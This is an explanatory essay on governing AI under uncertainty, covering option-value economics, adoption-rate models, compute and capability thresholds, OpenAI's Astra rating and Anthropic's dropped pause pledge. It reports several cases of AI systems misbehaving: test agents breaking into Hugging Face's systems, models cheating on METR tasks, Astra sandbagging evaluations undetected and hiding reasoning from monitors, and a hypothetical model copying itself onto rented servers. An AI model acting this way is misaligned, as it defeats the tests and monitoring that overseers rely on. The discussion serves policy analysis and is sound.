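Such tests take time, and people keep adopting a technology while governments run them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, a government could steer it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

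Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options available and choosing many small units over a few very large ones. A health service that buys diagnostic software from three suppliers can drop one that fails, but it has to pay for three contracts instead of one.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible decision. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes a planner who decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the planner learns what the future benefits will be at the start of the second period. In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the planner replaces those uncertain benefits with their average and decides immediately.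 This undervalues preservation, because the planner can use the new information to choose between preserving and developing the land only if it hasn't already been developed.

Suppose a government is deciding whether hospitals should hand over diagnosis to an AI system, after which they would lose the staff who could do the job without it. Using the system now brings a gain of 10. In the next period it brings another 20 with a probability of 70%, or a loss of 60 with a probability of 30%, if it turns out to make a serious kind of error. (These numbers are invented.) The expected results are

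- deploy now: 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 6
- wait one period and learn which case holds: 0.7 × 20 = 14
- wait one period and learn nothing: 0, because deploying then would lose 4 on average, so the government wouldn't do it

Delay is worthwhile only because of what the government learns. *Quasi-option value* is the value of keeping a choice open when useful information will arrive before the decision has to be made. Here it is 14 − 0 = 14, the value of waiting with the information minus the value of waiting without it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing it with the net advantage of waiting, which here is 14 − 6 = 8. Unlike quasi-option value, the net advantage can be negative. If using the system in the first period brought a gain of 25, deploying at once would be worth 21, more than the 14 from waiting, and the government should deploy even though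 it could never reverse the decision.

The gain of 20 in the good case doesn't affect the choice, because the government collects it whether it deploys now or later. By waiting, the government gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 18, so waiting would be better by 8 even if the gain were 200. People who argue that AI's benefits are too large to delay are therefore also assuming that delay would reduce the later benefits. That may be true of a medicine that patients need this year, or of a market that a competitor could capture.

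For waiting to beat deploying now, the research done during the delay must also have more than a 56% chance of finding the error, if there is one. A minister who proposes a pause should be able to name the research that will happen during it and say how likely it is to find an error.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to a project's scale. Economists have disagreed about how far it extends beyond these cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most economists recognise, although it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

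### When only use reveals the harm

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent learning", which comes from research whether or not anyone develops the land, from "dependent learning", which comes only from developing it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing their habitat, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a site contains enough oil to sell.

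If the diagnostic system's errors appear only when hospitals use it, a government that waits learns nothing and gets 0. It could instead try the system in a tenth of hospitals, which would keep their staff so that they could go back to working without it. If the trial settled the question, its expected total would be 15, with 1 in the first period and 14 in the second, compared with 6 for deploying everywhere at once. Even if the trial hospitals couldn't go back, the total would be 13.2.

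But a small trial may not settle the question. Suppose the chance of discovering the error equals the share of hospitals in the trial. A trial in 10% of hospitals would miss the error nine times in ten. A clean result would lower the probability of the bad case only from 30% to about 28%, and deploying everywhere would still lose on average. The trial would have to cover more than 22% of hospitals before a clean result justified wider deployment. A common error might show up in three hospitals, but an error that does damage only when most hospitals depend on the same system might not show up in any trial small enough to be safe.

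### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to a whole economy. A planner decides, sector by sector, when to replace an old technology with a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage in each sector using it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. The planner learns about this risk only as time passes, becoming more optimistic with each year without a disaster, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

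Under these assumptions, the planner should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster will happen eventually. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what the sector produces. The odds of a disaster, given that none has happened after *t* years, are

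0.25 × e^(−0.05*t*)

so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If productivity grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

Two things explain the surprising result that a better technology should take longer to spread. First, the potential damage grows as fast as the technology does. Second, output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, so most of the value lies far in the future and a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. The result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

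The very long delays also depend on the assumption that both technologies start at the same quality, so the first adopters would gain nothing. Under the model's adoption rule, with 2.6% growth, even the safest sectors would wait about 18 years. If the new technology were 20% better from the start, they would wait about three years, although full adoption would still take about 35. The model therefore gives a government better reasons to go slowly in the most dangerous sectors than to hold back every use of AI.

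In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the others have to wait until a set date. (Regulators more often use the term for a supervised trial.) Both the sector-specific tax and the sandbox require the government to know roughly where the damage would be greatest.

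### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans calls learning that needs only time "lab learning" and thinks it is the wrong assumption for many of AI's harms. In the model that Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, presents, there are two periods, and a harmful technology may show its harm only if people use it. The more of the economy adopts it in the first period, the likelier the harm is to appear before the government decides about the second. The chance of learning about the harm has the following effects on how much AI the government should allow in the first period:

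| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Allow more | Allow less if the government would otherwise adopt; allow more, or the same, if it would otherwise refuse |
| In the lab | No change | Allow less if the government would otherwise adopt; no change if it would otherwise refuse |

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit *b* of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d* of 3. The next period counts for δ = 0.9 as much as this one. (These figures are invented too.) Without any prospect of learning, the government should adopt only if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*, or 33%. If it can learn through use and reverse course, it should adopt at any probability below

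(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*) = 1.9 / 3.9 = 49%

because a bad first period would at least tell it to stop. (Gans's review draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the draft give a plus.)

If adoption is irreversible, the government should move towards partial adoption. At a 25% probability of harm, it would adopt the technology everywhere if it couldn't learn, but should start with about 78% adoption if it can. At 35%, it would refuse the technology if it couldn't learn, but should allow about 46% adoption if it can. Being able to learn can therefore justify less adoption as well as more. In a later article for a general audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for small-scale experiments, instead of a pause in development, to identify harms while there is still time to limit the damage.

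The two models differ largely in their factual assumptions, and the facts vary from one use of AI to another. Testers can find out before release whether an AI model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, but no lab test can show what happens to education when every student has a chatbot. Gans points out that such a tool could demotivate students in the short term and give them new ways to learn in the longer term. Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Both models are therefore compatible with trying chatbots in schools early, under close observation, while delaying the release of a downloadable AI model until someone has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

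Learning through use also means accepting one period of damage. That is tolerable when the damage is cheating in exams, but if the first visible sign of a problem could be the catastrophe, there would be no second period in which to apply the lesson.

### Irreversible rules and impatient rivals

Regulation can be hard to undo too. A company that closes a research laboratory because of a new rule may not reopen it after the rule is repealed. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the possibility of lasting damage is a reason to act now, while compliance spending is a reason to wait, because firms cannot recover that money if the policy proves unnecessary.

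Pindyck's example is a policy that costs $2 billion and stops a pollutant from accumulating. On a conventional calculation, adopting it today is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it. But the government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the pollution turns out to be costly. If 2% of the pollutant disperses each year, waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% disperses, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. A modest change in how long the harm lasts therefore reverses the advice, and for AI nobody has a comparable measurement of how long either the harms or the effects of regulation would last. Officials who say that "irreversibility" settles the matter have usually considered only irreversible harm or only the irreversible effects of regulation. An expiry or review clause can make a rule easier to undo, but it can't restore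 a laboratory lost because of the rule.

Waiting is also less attractive if other countries won't wait. Return to the diagnostic system, and suppose that two countries are considering a similar technology whose harms cross borders, such as software that attackers can exploit. If both deploy it and the bad case occurs, each loses 60, half of it because of the other's deployment. Each country's expected results are

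| | The other country waits | The other country deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn | 14 | 5 |
| Deploy now | 15 | 6 |

Each country does better by deploying, whatever the other does. So both deploy and get 6 each, though each would get 14 if both waited. "Our rivals won't wait" is a sound reason for one country to deploy here, but an equally good reason to seek an agreement. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for deploying early would make both wait, provided each could detect a violation. If much less of the harm crossed borders, waiting would be the better choice even without an agreement.

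### How much evidence to demand first

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the policymaker's version of Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting before the evidence is strong may produce ineffective or unnecessary rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to harms that arrive quickly.

One response is to insist on evidence of harm before regulating. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against setting that standard too high. The available evidence isn't a fair sample of the risks, because companies control much of the relevant information and researchers focus more on harms that are familiar or easy to measure. They compare demands for more proof with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They therefore think the first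 aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can exploit a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in a particular case. Somebody who opposes a licence because nobody has shown that it would work may be sincere. Casper and his colleagues make a stronger case for rules that produce information, because those rules are useful to both sides. If AI is less dangerous than its critics fear, good evidence is the best way to show it.

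*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The report takes no position on particular legislation. It recommends that policymakers consider evidence beyond observed harms, including simulations, the history of comparable technologies, and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Medicine can often require randomised trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that.

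This broader standard is reasonable, although it leaves more room for argument. A regulator could choose tobacco as the comparison and its opponents could choose an earlier scare that came to nothing. Bommasani and colleagues don't offer a formula for weighing one kind of evidence against another, and their stronger contribution is a set of policies that would produce better evidence:

- Developers would publish more about their data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release and their models' effects afterwards.
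- Outside researchers would get a "safe harbour", or legal protection, when they test models for dangers.
- Employees who report dangers would have protection from retaliation.
- Governments would collect reports of harm after release, as medicines regulators do for side effects.

An article in *Science* later in 2025, led by Bommasani, likewise recommends that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers and monitor harms afterwards. In Gans's terms, the tests are lab learning and the reports of harm are learning through use. A government that relies on only one will miss problems the other would have caught.

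How quickly the information arrives matters as much as its quality. In the hospital example, suppose a test finds the serious error in 40% of the cases where it exists. If the government has to wait a whole period for the result, the expected value is 3.2, which is worse than the 6 from deploying immediately. If the test is ready before the first period begins, the expected value is

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 50 = 12

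so the same mediocre test doubles the value of the project. Governments can't usually get results that fast unless they have hired the testers and secured access to the model beforehand. And if nobody has the authority to stop a system that fails, the test adds nothing to the 6.

### Radical optionality

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has turned these points into a general strategy. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build institutions, information channels and legal authority quickly, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. They make four assumptions:

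1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Its capabilities, its benefits and risks, and the best way to govern it are profoundly uncertain.
3. A technology with such large effects on national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

An earlier preview also listed the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published summary omits it, and the argument is better without it, because people who expect AI to be mostly harmful also have reasons to want a competent regulator.

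In the preview, Winter and Bullock propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure information sharing with allies, government testing of models before release, and voluntary standards for protecting models from theft. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They reject leaving safety to the market, because competition pushes companies to move fast and the public bears much of the risk. They reject strict precautionary rules too, which could drive development to countries with less oversight.

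The preview claims that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies, with the costs falling on taxpayers. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but much less certain for mandatory testing, since a test that delays a release for months reduces the developer's sales and makes users wait for the benefits. The preview also argues that virtually any measure that even marginally improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about arguments from enormous stakes applies here too. A government still has to ask which measures improve the odds most, especially when they compete for the same few experts.

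These powers carry risks. A minister who can suspend a dangerous model in an emergency could also threaten a company whose chatbot criticises the government. Confidential reports on frontier models would be valuable to foreign spies and to officials who want to favour a particular firm. Legislators can reduce these risks by limiting the grounds for using a power, requiring a court to review each use and making the power lapse unless they renew it. But each safeguard slows the response, and the main reason for creating the power in advance is to act quickly in a crisis. Waiting until a crisis to write the law may not be safer, because frightened legislators tend to grant broad powers with few limits.

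A more basic difficulty is that companies can remove the government's options while it waits. If hospitals dismiss their diagnosticians while the regulator is still hiring inspectors, the expected value remains 6, however good the inspectors eventually become. Holding back restrictive rules keeps the government's options open only if deployment is reversible in the meantime. The strategy therefore needs an exception for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. The government may have to delay such steps before its new institutions are ready.

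Keeping options open can also become an excuse for never deciding. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the uncertainty ends at a known date and the planner then chooses. With AI, another study or a more capable model is always on its way, so an official who dislikes every available choice can keep finding reasons to wait. A government can guard against this by writing down, when it decides to wait, what it expects to learn, by when, and what finding would make it act.

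## Thresholds that turn uncertain evidence into duties

A threshold is a measured level at which a duty or safeguard begins. Officials have the start of one once they write down which finding would make them act. Two experts may disagree about whether an AI model has a 1% or a 30% chance of enabling a catastrophe, but still agree on how much computing power its developer used to train it, or on whether it passed a particular test. A legislator can attach a duty to either measurement without waiting for the experts to agree about the risk. Their disagreement matters again when somebody has to choose the level, but they can then settle it once for a whole class of models.

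### How small a chance justifies a safeguard

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs C is worth taking when the probability of losing L is above C/L. If C is 2 and L is 100, the threshold is 2%.

With those costs, an AI developer should add a safeguard unless it can show that the chance of danger is below 2%, and tests are rarely good enough to show that. Suppose the developer starts by giving a model a 20% chance of being dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. (These figures are invented.) If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still

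(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.03

or 3%, so the developer should add the safeguard even after a clean result. This is why a company may reasonably act when it merely "cannot rule out" a danger. The same phrase is a poor reason for an expensive measure. If cancelling the model cost 60, the break-even probability would be 60%, and even a model that failed the test would have only a 53% chance of being dangerous.

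A safeguard that costs C and has probability *q* of preventing a loss L breaks even when the probability of that loss is C/(*q*L). Real costs are seldom public, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a company spent $1 billion a year running a model, monitoring would cost another $200 million. If that monitoring had a 50% chance of preventing a $20 billion disaster, it would be worth buying when the disaster's annual probability was above 2%.

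But the company, like the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, may bear only part of the damage. If it expected to bear a tenth of it, its own break-even probability would be 20%. This gap is one reason to put thresholds in law.

### Thresholds based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047.

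| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Company size | No revenue test | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
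| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model before anyone can use it. The result also gives some indication of what the model will be able to do, because similar models trained with more computing power are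 generally more capable.

Computing power is a weaker guide to a model's abilities when training methods change. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability each year (an assumed rate), after 3.3 years a developer could build with 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁶. A new model could then match one that California's law only just covers today, yet fall well below the law's threshold. Counting training operations also leaves out the computing a model uses when it reasons at length about a question. A threshold based on that count can miss a small model trained on a larger one's answers, or a specialised biology model that is dangerous in a single field.

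The opposite error is to impose duties meant for dangerous models on the developer of a large but mediocre one. The AI Act provides a way to correct both errors, but the developer has to argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission has to make the case for designating one below it. A small but dangerous model therefore stays outside the rules until an official notices it.

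California's definition has no such exceptions, and its revenue test reflects how easily a company can afford compliance, which affects C. Revenue reveals little about L, since a start-up with few customers could train a model as dangerous as a large company's. The test spares small firms a heavy cost but leaves less known about some of the models they build.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and want lawmakers to start from what a rule is supposed to achieve. A compute level works well for deciding which companies must tell the government what they are building, because a mistaken report costs little. It would be a crude basis for banning a release. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric itself as well as change the number. (Both laws provide for later changes to their definitions.)

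### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

AI companies use another kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. Their safety frameworks contain if-then commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain capability. A company can make such a commitment without predicting when the capability will arrive, but someone has to recognise it when it does.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The level was meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models. It made the model harder to steal and added filters against a narrow range of weapons-related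 requests. Most users would never make such a request, so the filters would affect them little. When a precaution has so small a downside, the cost-loss rule supports taking it even if the probability of harm is low.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had been preparing for the decision since June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

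Neither decision is easy to judge afterwards, because if no harm occurs, the safeguard may have worked or the danger may never have existed. "Cannot rule out" is no better defined than Kent's "serious possibility", since it fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance. A company could publish the probability it had in mind so that readers could check whether the safeguard was proportionate.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

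OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra are more informative, because the company moved from suspicion to a firm rating within a month. The level above High in its framework is "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

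On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the safeguards were ready, as the company's framework required.

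OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms the Critical rating and describes the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

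This is strong evidence of skill, but the rating still took judgement because the definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the announcement describes expert tests against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which the cost-loss rule favours when the possible harm is large. A company under more commercial pressure could have cited the word "many" as a reason to wait.

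### What the rating changed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and less than four weeks after first raising the possibility. The Critical level therefore altered the terms of the release more than its timing:

- A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first. Access for other defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
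- OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is much less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Attempts aren't really independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including filters outside the model and closer checks on risky accounts. But whether all the layers together are good enough is a separate question from whether the model crossed the threshold, and OpenAI answered both questions itself. (Outside evaluators are the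 subject of a later section.)

It is also hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists that incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and didn't restart its largest run until 28 August.

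The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in the thresholds. The damage came from models rated below Critical, OpenAI's top level, since Astra was the first model to receive that rating and was not involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were working inside a test, where those safeguards did not apply. A duty that begins at release comes too late for a model that can do harm during testing.

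Since then OpenAI has relied less on a single threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The long-term aim is a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

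One reason for the change may be that the High and Critical thresholds no longer distinguish between new flagship models once all of them exceed both. A review at each stage applies to every model. It also shifts the burden of proof, because the developer has to show safety before continuing, instead of continuing until a test shows danger. This brings the approach closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding how much proof is enough.

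### When one test gives three answers

A threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ because of how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

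Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on the first estimate and covered on the other two, so the scoring convention would determine whether the law applied to it. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Time horizons would take about 14 months to grow that much even if they doubled every three months, as they roughly did between 2024 and early 2026.

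A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But it may have shown that it can defeat controls, which matters more to a security official than whether it can write the software. METR had warned a month earlier, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are far above that limit. A regulator could reasonably treat all models above the limit as covered until someone builds a better test, but that would mean giving up on ranking them.

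Models may also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules in general, but a low score is less reassuring if a model can hide its abilities. In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had a 3% chance of being dangerous. If hiding their abilities let half of all dangerous models pass, instead of one in ten, that chance would be 14%.

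OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Reading that reasoning is one of the main safeguards that the Critical rating triggered. A safeguard that weakens as models improve can be least reliable when a model crosses the threshold that requires it.

### Perplexity as a shared threshold

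In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a model's cooperation in a test. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower value means better predictions.

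On OpenAI's own collection of computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability these models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

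The measure would have two advantages over existing thresholds. Developers can track it while a model is training, whereas many capability tests need a finished model. It would also reflect improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for that reason. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

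Pachocki lists several weaknesses of a perplexity limit. Companies use different test data, and a discrepancy of 0.06 between two datasets would be as large as the whole distance from the mathematics model to his danger zone. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a perplexity limit alone would not distinguish GPT-4 from a powerful reasoning model built on the same base. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Near it, small improvements would mean large gains in ability, so setting the limit slightly too low could be a serious mistake.

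OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, calls for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each in a series of thresholds. It favours perplexity alongside other tests, and would make the ability to monitor a model the condition for passing the first threshold. It does not propose a figure for the limit or anyone to enforce it. The company has usefully published its own results despite some competitive disadvantage, but an agreement would also need a common dataset and a way to check what each company reports.

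### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Even a precise threshold has no effect if the developer changes its mind about how to respond. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

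Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead.

Under the cost-loss rule, Anthropic's argument depends less on how dangerous its models are than on how much of the danger would remain if it stopped. Suppose a pause costs 2 and the company's next model could cause a loss of 100. If nobody else would build such a model, pausing breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2%. If rivals would soon create 90% of the same danger anyway, the pause prevents a loss of only 10 and breaks even at 20%. How much danger would remain is a factual question, and a company with a commercial interest in continuing is not well placed to answer it alone.

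Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, told *Time* that he liked its emphasis on openness about risk. But he worried that without clear cut-offs, danger could grow gradually without triggering a warning. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, raises a related objection to an existing Anthropic provision that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Mengesha considers a transparent, conditional rule the right kind of mechanism, but points out that Anthropic used it to relax a commitment. If every developer has such a clause, one careless company can lower everyone's standards.

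Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, or longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The announcement is evidence that a company can delay training without a binding promise. But because no published threshold triggered the delay, outsiders couldn't have predicted it and can't tell what would trigger another.

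In the same announcement, the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for laws that would bind his competitors too. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei wants to stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. A rule for everyone fits the company's reason for dropping the pledge, since no company would have to pause alone, at least within one country. The waiting period would also be easier to enforce than a capability test, because it depends on a date. But it would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and 90 days might not be enough to understand the dangerous one.

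Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts think CEO Dario Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That commitment has no measurable threshold. Casar's ban has a similar problem, since a regulator would need a test for which systems are beyond human control.

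### Knowing how others will respond

Companies' thresholds also differ, and Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest how much harm this can do. Players contribute to a common fund, and all suffer a disaster if the total falls short of a threshold. Mengesha reports that when players are unsure where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

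For example, suppose a disaster would cost each company 20, a unit of precaution costs 1, and the group has already bought 99 units. If everyone knows that 100 units are needed to prevent the disaster, the last one saves its buyer 20, so it is well worth buying. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 51 to 150, one more unit has only a 1% chance of making the difference. Its expected value to the buyer is then 0.2, which is less than its price, so no company buys it.

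Better measurement would help, but Mengesha argues that actors can usefully disclose what they would do in a crisis before they agree on probabilities or levels. Existing frameworks specify when a company will tighten its own safeguards but include little about how it would act with others during a crisis. If a model copied itself onto rented servers but couldn't improve itself further, the cloud provider might wait for a request from the developer, the developer for instructions from a government agency, and the agency for the provider to confirm what happened. The model would keep running in the meantime, even though each party's threshold was sensible on its own.

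His remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file a plan for each one, giving the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, much as national capability planning does within a single government. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or publicly funded computing. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

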